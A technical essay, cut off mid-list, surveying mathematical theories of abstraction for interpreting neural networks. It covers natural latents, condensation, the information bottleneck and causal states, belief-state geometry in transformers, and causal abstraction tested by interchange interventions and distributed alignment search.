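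Even where every condition holds, a guaranteed translation may amount to less than a shared concept. Bob's latent could be the raw data in X₁, in which case his "concept" of the bicycle's colour is a list of pixels from which someone could work the colour out. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latents contain Alice's information, but not that a single feature holds it, and it puts no limit on the effort needed to extract it. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect more than the theorem guarantees. A system with limited bandwidth between its inputs and its predictions should tend to store the smallest mediator, while one that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to track whatever it can read from several of them. Natural latents fit both descriptions. These are plausible pressures on a trained network, but they are not part of the theorem, and experiments would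 have to measure how strong they are.

Redundancy also rules out many things that people care about. A person could in principle send a machine to examine a distant place and then read a natural latent from the machine's internals, without examining the place themselves. This works for a reactor's temperature, but it would not work for a guard's loyalty if no single measurement can establish it.

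### Exact values and shared estimates

The 2025 paper requires each observable to determine the latent's value, or nearly so. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents of this kind deterministic. An earlier version of the paper used a weaker, stochastic kind, where each observable only has to support the same estimate of the latent as both observables together. For example, two batches of a million coin flips will support almost identical estimates of the coin's bias, but no number of flips will determine the bias exactly. The bias is therefore close to being a stochastic natural latent, but it has to be rounded off to get a deterministic one.

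Stochastic natural latents apply to more real systems, but deterministic ones give a much cleaner guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to get both advantages and announced a proof that an approximate deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does, but then found a fatal flaw in it. The exact case is easy to prove, but the approximate case is still open, as they acknowledged in an update to the post that introduced the paper. Until someone settles it, the strongest form of the theorem covers fewer cases than the examples of gases and dice might suggest.

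### Condensation

A natural latent has to be readable from every observable, but many concepts concern only some observables. In a photograph of a street, one latent might describe the light over the whole scene, another the colour of one car, and a third a scratch on that car's door. Sam Eisenstat, an alignment researcher, set out a theory of collections of latents like these in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025).

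Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a fixed list, and the clerk answers from a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The theory penalizes only the amount of text fetched, not shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

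The most efficient arrangement gives differential equations their own notebook, tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because both subjects need them. If each question had a separate notebook, a visitor who asked about both subjects would get the same material twice. Ordinary compression would also work poorly, because it would squeeze everything into one dense volume that the clerk would have to fetch for even the smallest question.

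In the probabilistic version, the questions become "given variables" and the notebooks become latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of givens it contributes to. The latents whose scope includes a given must together be enough to reconstruct it. For any set S of givens, the cost is the conditioned score:

score(S) = Σ H(Y_T | latents above Y_T), summed over every scope T that overlaps S

Here Y_T is the latent with scope T, and the latents above it are those whose scope strictly contains T. The clerk always fetches those as well, so the text of Y_T can leave out anything they already cover. The score is always at least the joint entropy of the givens in S. If it equals that entropy for every S, the latents form a perfect condensation.

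*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw if it is tools. Together the three words hold 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits must be read to recover various sets of words, under three ways of organizing the same information.

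| Filing | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement reaches the minimum everywhere. In the last arrangement, word 1 has to carry its own copy of the topic, so the topic counts twice in any question that involves word 1 and another word. To score well, someone has to identify the right shared information and give it the right scope.

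### How far two condensations correspond

Eisenstat's main result is that two good condensations of the same givens must approximately match. In the perfect case, the correspondence is between bundles, each made up of the latent with a given scope and all the latents above it. Each bundle in Alice's condensation and the corresponding bundle in Bob's determine each other exactly.

Individual latents need not correspond. For the first word, Alice might file a single bit meaning "the first of the two options", while Bob files the whole word "cat". Both arrangements are perfect, because Bob's word adds only 1 bit for a clerk who already has the topic. Alice's bit determines Bob's word only when combined with the topic, since on its own it could equally mean "hammer".

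When the scores are good but imperfect, some of a bundle's information may be in neighbouring latents instead. Eisenstat's general theorem then compares Alice's bundle with a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents, as Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty by how far the latents depart from the independence pattern of a perfect condensation.

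Gillen and Chiang also prove several links with natural latents. One can build a condensation from any natural latent by filing the latent under all the observables and each observable under itself. This at most doubles the error. The topic of the three words is an exact natural latent, and the construction turns it into one of the perfect arrangements above. In the other direction, one can take a good condensation, choose some of the observables, and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. This collection approximately mediates between the chosen observables and can be recovered from all but one of them. It is a natural latent in the full sense only if the chosen observables have almost no finer structure among themselves. The agreement between two natural latents is therefore a special case of the agreement between two condensations.

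Alice's natural latent translates into any mediator Bob uses, however badly he has organised it. Eisenstat's theorem gives a useful comparison only when both agents organise their latents well, but it covers a whole hierarchy of concepts and includes the private detail of each observable, which natural latents leave out.

Demski adds that the givens can be any questions that interest the agents, not just observations. They can include questions about things the agents already believe in but can't see. Eisenstat considers his theory less objective than Wentworth's. He finds the idea of a universally correct way to represent the world too strong, and aims to explain what agents can have in common without one. But Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this reservation, because once the givens are fixed, any two perfect condensations agree.

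### Where condensation runs short

A perfect condensation requires that each latent can be read from any single given in its scope, which is redundancy at every level of the hierarchy. This is often impossible. Demski traces the problem to negative interaction information. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, and the three givens are the result of each flip and whether the results match. Each given holds 1 bit, any two hold 2 bits, and all three still hold only 2. For every question to be answerable by reading as few bits as possible, the library would need a 1-bit notebook for each pair of givens and a notebook of minus 1 bit for all three, which is impossible.

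Gillen and Chiang give a noisier example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that generates the points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, is inefficient for most sets of points, because a question about the last point alone requires all the earlier points. A model that produces all 36 from a single block of random numbers is efficient only for questions about all of them. Latents for the shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster come much closer to the minimum for most sets. They don't reach it because a few points don't locate a centre exactly.

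*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a looser standard, "almost perfect condensation", that deals with part of this problem. A latent must be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the givens in its scope, rather than from each one. For example, if each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a bag of dice with unknown biases, no single sum reveals a die's bias, but many sums involving that die do, so its bias can count as a latent. If the scopes also differ enough from one another, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, each of Alice's latents corresponds to a small set of Bob's. The post presents these claims informally, without a full proof. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) later shows that a low conditioned score is a stronger requirement than almost perfect condensation.

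Counting givens is a crude way to measure how informative they are. A hundred points close together on a photographed tree reveal less about its shape than a hundred scattered ones, so *Research directions in condensation* suggests replacing the count with some measure of coverage. Another difficulty is that the tree's overall shape and the position of one large branch are different latents at similar scales. There may be too few points away from the branch to determine the tree's shape, while sets of points that include the branch mix the two latents. Intermediate cases like this are common in everyday scenes, but the cleanest correspondence theorems require well-separated scales.

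Two of the theory's simplifications also limit how well it applies to minds. It accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of using it, so it ignores computation, as the theory of natural latents does. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once, a rule that Demski concedes is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. The property Demski (2026) values most in *Condensation and relevance* is local relevance, the ability to answer a typical question from a small part of the store. Human concepts clearly have this property, but whether a network's concepts do depends on how it was trained, and nothing in the theorem requires it.

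### The condensation score on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains no experiments on neural networks. When asked about applications, one of them replied that anyone applying the theory directly to language models was probably confused about both abstraction and language. They plan to complete a theory of agency first. Condensation is easier to try out because it defines a score that researchers can compute for any proposed set of latents.

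Kirchner did this with a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) and with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. He took 50,000 short stretches of text and recorded the activations at the last word of each. He then broke the activations into features in three ways: a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation), and random directions as a control. He reduced each feature to on or off and defined its scope as the word positions it shared information with. The score measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing every word whole.

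He began with artificial data that contained seven known concepts, each active 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It scored best when its features were active on 15% of inputs, which matched the concepts' rate even though it had not been given that figure. On the opening words of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again beat PCA, which beat the random directions, but the margins were smaller. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about every position in the stretch of text.

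PCA won a third test easily. GPT-2 read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the shared concept was which of 50 words was repeated. Identifying that word takes about 5.6 bits, and each method had four on-off features to express it. The sparse autoencoder used each feature for one word, so all four were off for 92% of inputs and together carried about 0.6 bits. PCA's features each picked out roughly a fifth of the words, and four such features can carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends partly on whether a method's features have the same form as the concept. A sparse autoencoder may break one many-valued concept into dozens of fragments that all share a scope.

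On random stretches of web text, no method beat storing the words whole by more than about 0.1 bits. The text may still contain shared concepts. Kirchner used word positions as the givens, and a position such as "fourth word" means something at the start of a children's story but very little in the middle of an arbitrary web page. Parts of a sentence, such as its subject and verb, might work better. The number of possible scopes also doubles with each additional given, so nobody could check all of them for a long text.

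Kirchner says he ranked ways of extracting features and did not test Eisenstat's theorem. A direct test would train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, keep the features that score well, and measure whether the bundles in one determine those in the other. If both scored close to the minimum and still failed to match, the mistake would lie in the choice of givens, the scopes or the measurements, because the theorem rules out that outcome. More likely, neither would score close enough for the theorem to guarantee much.

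## Abstraction as choosing what to keep for a prediction

Whether a latent is natural depends on the observables and how one divides them, not on what anyone wants to know. On the second view, a summary of a system can be right only for predicting a chosen target.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives the example of recorded speech. A transcript takes up far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps everything needed by someone who wants the words. But it loses almost everything that would help identify the speaker, and for that purpose it would be better to keep the pitch and accent and discard the words.

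Naming the target of the prediction makes the summary's loss measurable. The loss is how much more uncertain the target becomes when the summary replaces the full description.

### Lossless summaries

Let X be the full description of a system, Y the target, and T a summary computed from X. T is a sufficient statistic for Y if, for someone who already knows T, the rest of X reveals nothing more about Y:

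I(X;Y | T) = 0

The full description always passes this test, so the aim is to find the smallest summary that does. That summary, called the minimal sufficient statistic, groups two values of X together exactly when they imply the same probabilities for Y.

Suppose a system reads three fair bits and outputs the majority value. For predicting the output, the output itself is a lossless one-bit summary of the input. The number of ones is also lossless, but it takes 1.811 bits because it distinguishes inputs that give the same output, such as 110 and 111. The first input bit alone is as short as the output, but it leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the output because the two agree only three-quarters of the time.

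The ranking changes if the target is the parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even):

| Summary | Bits kept | Uncertainty left about the majority | Uncertainty left about the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of ones | 1.811 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Parity | 1 | 0.811 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.811 | 1 |

The majority and the parity together determine the number of ones, so that number is the smallest summary that preserves both. Each new target can add to what the summary must hold, and someone who might ask any question about the bits has to keep all three.

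The measured loss also depends on which inputs are tested. If every test input is 000 or 111, the first bit always predicts the output correctly. Across all eight inputs, it is wrong a quarter of the time, for 011 and 100. An interpreter who tested only 000 and 111 could report, consistently with the results, that the system copies its first bit.

### Trading detail for accuracy

Exact sufficiency is often too strict. Suppose a forecaster distinguishes four equally common kinds of sky, followed by rain 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. No two of them imply the same chance of rain, so a lossless summary has to keep all four apart. Most data are like this, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, gives the rarity of exact minimal sufficient statistics as the reason for a looser method. (The grouping rule still works on such data, but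 it merges little or nothing.)

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory requires the user to say in advance how bad each error is. A distortion function d(x, t) gives the cost of representing x by t, and the rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average cost within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all summaries with average d(X, T) ≤ D

In the majority example, let the error be 1 when the summary indicates the wrong output and 0 otherwise. A summary with no errors needs 1 bit. A summary that is wrong a quarter of the time needs only 0.189 bits on average, achieved by reporting the majority, flipping it at random one time in four, and coding many reports together. Reporting only the first input bit gives the same error rate but uses a full bit, most of which describes details that don't affect the output.

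An interpreter can compare any proposed explanation with this curve. An explanation well above it contains detail that does not reduce the declared errors. No explanation can lie below it, so if one seems to, either the measurement is faulty or the set of inputs is unrepresentative.

Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing a distortion function amounts to choosing the features, and that the right choice is rarely known. Nobody can list exactly which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Their alternative, the information bottleneck, asks only for the target Y and its statistical relation to X. It chooses the summary that minimises

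I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is the amount of detail kept, the second is the information about the target, and β sets how many bits of detail one will keep to gain one bit of information about the target.

The full description of the four skies provides 0.405 bits of information about rain. Sorting the skies into "rain likely" and "rain unlikely" takes 1 bit and preserves 0.390 bits of that information. Separating all four requires a second bit and adds only 0.014 bits. If each sky must go into a single group, the best choice is to keep nothing when β is below about 2.6, use two groups when β is between about 2.6 and 70, and keep all four skies separate when β is higher.

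The general solution can also divide a value among several groups:

P(t | x) ∝ P(t) · exp(−β · D(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t)))

Here D is the KL divergence between the forecast from x and the forecast from its group, so the target determines the distortion function. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that mutual information began as an intuitive measure of relevance, and that the link with logarithmic loss came later. This loss measures the surprise at what happened, in bits, and is the usual training loss for language models. The information lost in a bottleneck is therefore the average increase in logarithmic loss when the best predictor uses only the summary instead of x.

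The bottleneck curve plots the most information about Y that one can keep for each amount of detail. An interpreter can use it to see where further detail adds little or no information about Y. For the majority system, the curve rises in a straight line to 1 bit and is then flat, so the obvious place to stop is where it flattens. The curve for the skies flattens sharply at about 1 bit. Where a curve bends only gradually, the target does not determine how fine the concepts should be, so someone has to choose β.

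Researchers have also used the bottleneck to explain how deep networks learn, treating each layer as a compressed version of the one before. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) reports that Saxe and colleagues argued in 2019 that the supporting results were specific to one experimental set-up. Their objection concerns this theory of training and does not affect the curve's use as a standard for judging summaries.

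### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, takes the past as X and the whole future as Y, and keeps all the information X carries about Y. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) put two pasts in the same causal state if and only if they imply the same probabilities for futures of every length.

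For example, suppose a source emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next symbol is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees 10 can't tell which of two points the source has reached. For both observers, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is certainly 0 for the first observer and is 1 with probability 3/4 for the second. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states.

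*Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible. Shalizi and Crutchfield add that the bottleneck should produce these states as β grows without limit. At any finite β, the bottleneck loses 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of detail it discards. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the choice of β "ad hoc", which they consider acceptable for compressing data but less suitable for describing the structure of a natural process.

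Several fields have arrived at essentially the same construction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) lists versions from computational mechanics and reinforcement learning, and Shalizi and Crutchfield found one in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1971 work on explanation. The uniqueness theorem helps explain this, because anyone who looks for the smallest perfect predictor will get the same groups.

The agents with the coin and the urn also have the same causal states. Both must keep track of how many heads and how many tails have come up, because those two numbers determine every forecast. One agent's estimate of the bias and the other's collection of balls describe the same causal state, and each can be calculated from the other. Concepts therefore depend on what an agent is trying to predict, but they aren't arbitrary, because the choice of target determines what the agent must keep track of.

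### Belief states in transformers

Neural networks are not perfect predictors, so whether they form anything like causal states has to be tested. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the model works but sees only its symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities make up a belief state, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. Belief states have essentially the same role as causal states, because they contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

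With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For one such model, Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Predicting the data perfectly requires infinitely many beliefs, even though three states are enough to generate it.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from at most ten symbols. They looked for a linear map from its residual stream (the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to) to the correct belief for each input. They found a two-dimensional slice of the final layer's activations that closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which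 input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

In Mess3, the belief can be worked out from the forecast for the next symbol, so this result can't show that the network kept more than the forecast. The results from Shai and colleagues' other process do show that it kept more. That process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ, and many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

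The network therefore kept distinctions that did not help predict the next symbol. These distinctions can help predict later symbols, so training on one symbol at a time rewards keeping information about the whole future. This has been proved for networks that carry a single memory forward. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols instead, so the result was not guaranteed. The beliefs also did not have to appear in linear form, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without representing them that way.

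These worlds were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the beliefs it represented. They also pointed out that beliefs about natural language or a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them in some way that nobody yet understood.

### Follow-ups in larger models and ordinary text

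Later work took up several of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which attention (the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier symbols) carries out a restricted form of Bayesian updating.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without training the models, they gave them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, so each language model had to infer the process from the sequence itself. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

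They also intervened on the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Writing a suitable belief into it left the predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made them much worse, so the later layers depend on that part. But the models often predicted no better than a predictor that uses only the last few letters, so their activations seem to have held more information about the process than their outputs reflected.

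Strings of letters are far from ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while an added signal pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one word fragment to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for chance.

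Most of that success came from recognising the current direction. A control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, although its training text had jumped among the eight directions without following the ring. The remaining 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of the ring. The average activations for the eight directions gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea measured how well a circle fitted them in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best.

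There is now good evidence that transformers form belief states when the hidden process is simple and known, but very little that they do so for ordinary language. Evidence from a planted variable does not show that models track the variables already present in language, such as the topic or the speaker's intention. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like shapes among the features of a pretrained language model, in which only one cluster of features passed tests of both prediction and intervention. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports related geometry in language models, but only for numerical tasks.

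### Compressing a simulated world

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the same ideas to the environment around an AI system. A designer wants to test an agent in a simulated world before releasing it, but a faithful simulation takes a lot of computation. The agent interacts with the world only through its actions and observations. If two simulations give the same probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however capable it is, so the designer can use whichever is more convenient.

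Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. At each step the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible arrangements. They suggest tracking only how many cards of each colour the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

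This works for a single pass through the deck. But after 13 moves without a shuffle, the colours repeat in the same order, so a perfect simulation also has to store that order. That takes at most 16,383 states, still a tiny fraction of the original number. The slip shows how much the prediction target matters, since two pasts can be equivalent for predicting the next few cards but not the fourteenth.

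Rosas and colleagues show that no single simulation is best for every purpose, and they examine three aims:

- **Using the least memory.** Merging states that behave identically reduces the number of states, but it often doesn't reach the minimum. Suppose the forecasts from state D equal those from A plus those from B minus those from C. D is then redundant, but replacing it requires a probability of −1 for C. If the designer allows negative probabilities, a known procedure always finds the smallest model. But nobody can run such a model step by step or easily say what its states mean.
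- **Finding what an agent could learn.** The causal states, extended to include actions, form the unique smallest model that an agent could compute from its own history as it goes along. The beliefs of any optimal predictor reduce to this model.
- **Tracing the causes of a bad outcome.** This calls for a model that runs backwards from the outcome, and not every model can do so.

The shortest exact description of a system may therefore be one that nobody can interpret, which is a problem for any method that treats compression as a sign of understanding. The proofs require the simulation to reproduce every probability exactly, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work.

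### Who chooses the target

The information bottleneck removes the need to choose a distortion function, but the prediction target Y still has to be chosen. For the robot, the sensors determine Y. They detect colours but not aces, so a casino owner who wanted to know where the aces were would learn nothing from the compressed model. Training similarly sets the target for a language model, and that target may differ from what an overseer wants to know.

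Wentworth would answer that the world largely determines the target, because most minds need to predict things at a distance. An exact natural latent is the minimal sufficient statistic of each observable for predicting the other, so the theory of natural latents is a special case in which the target is another part of the world. The two views still differ on how many useful targets call for the same summary, and the mathematics of compression does not settle this. In the three-bit example, the majority and the parity have little in common. If most targets in the real world are like that, people and machines with different aims will need different concepts. Wentworth's optimism is justified if a few summaries serve most purposes.

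### Average and worst-case loss

Both rate-distortion theory and the bottleneck measure average loss, which can hide rare failures. A behaviour that occurs on one input in 10,000 has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so a summary that leaves it out loses at most that much on average, but may still be wrong every time the behaviour occurs. A small average loss, including the losses researchers have measured in language models, is therefore not very reassuring for an overseer looking for rare but dangerous actions.

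The alternative is to measure the largest loss on any single input. By that standard, the first of the three bits fails completely as a summary of the majority, however rare 011 and 100 are. But this requires finding the inputs on which a summary fails, which is easy with eight possible inputs and impossible to do exhaustively for a language model. Causal states avoid the problem in principle, because they merge two pasts only if their forecasts agree exactly, even if one of them is rare, though they may compress very little.

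### How concepts combine

A summary can contain all the right information and still be hard to reason with. Suppose four kinds of animal are equally common: plain horses, striped horses, plain donkeys and striped donkeys. One code uses one bit for the species and another for the stripes. A second code numbers the kinds from 1 to 4 in an arbitrary order. Both use 2 bits and lose nothing, so they score the same under the bottleneck. But someone who has seen only the first three kinds could describe a striped donkey with the first code, while they would need a new number to describe it with the second.

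Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, makes this objection more generally. She compares ten mathematical frameworks on thirteen things that minds do with concepts, and judges that information theory naturally supports abstraction, communication, discrimination and learning, but not composition or inference. Information theory measures what a representation preserves but describes little of how the parts fit together. The ratings are her own, and she accepts that one can add the missing structure. A translator would have to add it, because people use concepts in combination.

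Networks may develop some of this structure on their own. Jerpelea describes a 2026 follow-up in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on several hidden processes at once. The networks represented the belief about each process separately, in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. That arrangement should be much easier to translate than one that mixes the beliefs, although the bottleneck would score the two equally.

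## Causal abstraction: testing a translation by intervention

A summary can keep everything needed to predict a network's output and still be wrong about how the network computes it. One program might add three numbers as (x + y) + z and another as x + (y + z). Their answers always agree, like the forecasts of the agents with the coin and the urn, but someone who changes the intermediate sum in each program will see the difference in the answers.

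Causal abstraction, the third view, applies this idea to translations. A human-readable model is a correct translation of a network if intervening on the network and then translating what happens always gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the human-readable model. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out much of the mathematics for causal models in general in 2019. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues have developed it into a theory of how to explain neural networks.

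Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that, in one sense, a network's weights and activations already provide a full causal explanation of its every output. But nobody learns much from reading billions of multiplications. Researchers can measure and alter every part of a network exactly, which they can't do with brains or economies, so they can test any claim about what happens inside it.

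### Intervening and translating

The human-readable side is a high-level causal model with variables and a rule for computing each one. In the first adding program, the variables are x, y, z, an inner sum S = x + y, and the output S + z. A network is also a causal model, because a fixed rule computes each activation from earlier ones, but it has far more variables. We intervene on either model by holding one variable at a chosen value, instead of the value its rule would give, and computing everything downstream as usual.

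Let L be the network, H the high-level model, and i an intervention on the network. The translation has two parts. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the high-level model, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The two agree exactly if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. The alignment map is the function that specifies this, by matching each variable to the activations that play its role. In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable has its own group of neurons, a rule converts the group's values into the variable's value, and any other neurons go unused.

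In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand to illustrate this. The task is to tell whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the network compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The alignment map for the first variable therefore only has to check whether the two neurons have equal values.

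### Swapping the inner sum

Most tests use an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input (the base) with the value computed on another (the source). Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks that a group of neurons holds x + y. The base is 1, 2, 3, so x + y is 3 and the output is 6. The source is 4, 5, 7, so x + y is 9. Putting 9 into the high-level model's base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the researcher is right, the network should also output 12 when the researcher copies the neurons' values from the source run into the base run.

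Other outputs would suggest other hypotheses:

| Output after the swap | What the neurons seem to hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 12 | x + y |
| 13 | y + z |
| 16 | The whole total |

If the source's third number were 6 instead of 7, neurons that held y + z would also produce 12, and the test could not distinguish the two hypotheses.

A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's.

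Unlike a probe, a swap shows whether the network uses the information it carries. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, part of a system represents a property only if the system uses the information that part carries about the property and that information could be wrong.

### Learning the alignment map

Trained networks rarely store one variable in one group of neurons. Suppose a layer of the adding network has two neurons, one holding S + z and the other S − z. They hold 6 and 0 on the base input, and 16 and 2 on the source input. Copying the first neuron's value from the source makes the network output 16, and copying the second's leaves the output at 6. No swap of whole neurons gives 12, yet the layer contains the inner sum S, which is half the total of the two neurons. Changing S from 3 to 9 while holding z at 3 sets the neurons to 12 and 6, and the network then outputs 12.

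In effect, the researcher has to rotate the axes before making the swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a variable in it, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
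2. For each pair of inputs, the program rotates the layer's activations for both, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish its computation.
3. It compares the network's output with the high-level model's output under the matching intervention.
4. It adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeats the process with new pairs.

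The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not used in the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) changed the method so that the program also learns the number of dimensions, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model that had to judge whether a price lay between two limits.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a clear success on Pythia-1b, an open language model with a billion parameters. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter", which call for "is" and "are". With a slightly extended version of DAS, they copied a single coordinate from one sentence to the other at the last word fragment of the subject. They measured how much more probable the new verb form became relative to the old one, rather than counting right answers, because several continuations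 are grammatical. The second layer scored highest, at 4.3.

A perfect score can still be misleading about what the network has computed. In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect alignments in small networks for two relations: whether two objects are equal, and whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). The equality representation did not break down further, but the entailment representation consisted of parts that encoded which words were present, so the network may not have computed the relation by that point in the network.

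This can happen in the adding network. Suppose a layer stores x, y and z in three neurons before adding any of them. If we rotate the axes so that one measures x + y, then copy that coordinate from the source, 1, 2, 3 becomes 4, 5, 3. The network outputs 12 and passes the test. It would also pass a test for y + z at the same layer. The result correctly shows that the answer depends on x and y only through their sum, but to learn which sum the network computes first, we would have to test a later layer, where the separate numbers are no longer available.

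### Measuring the error

Real networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly. Approximate causal abstraction replaces the demand for equality with a measure of error:

error = average over i of d(τ(Run(L with i)), Run(H with ω(i)))

Here d is the distance between what the high-level model predicts and what the network does. If d is 0 for a correct output and 1 for an incorrect one, the error is 1 minus IIA. For the adding network, the numerical difference may be a better choice of d, since an output of 11 would then count as a smaller error than an output of 6 when the correct answer is 12. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) accordingly treats IIA as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

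The figure needs a baseline. Suppose that half of all pairs match in the task with two pairs of objects. A random source then agrees with the base about the first pair half the time, and in those cases the swap should leave the output unchanged. A map whose swaps never change the output would therefore score 50%.

An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. An IIA of 95% could mean that the abstraction fails occasionally on every kind of input, or that an adding network uses the inner sum for small numbers and another method for large ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore sorts inputs by whether the abstraction holds for them, and uses the failures to improve the high-level model.

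### When any network matches any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits alignment maps to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

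1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
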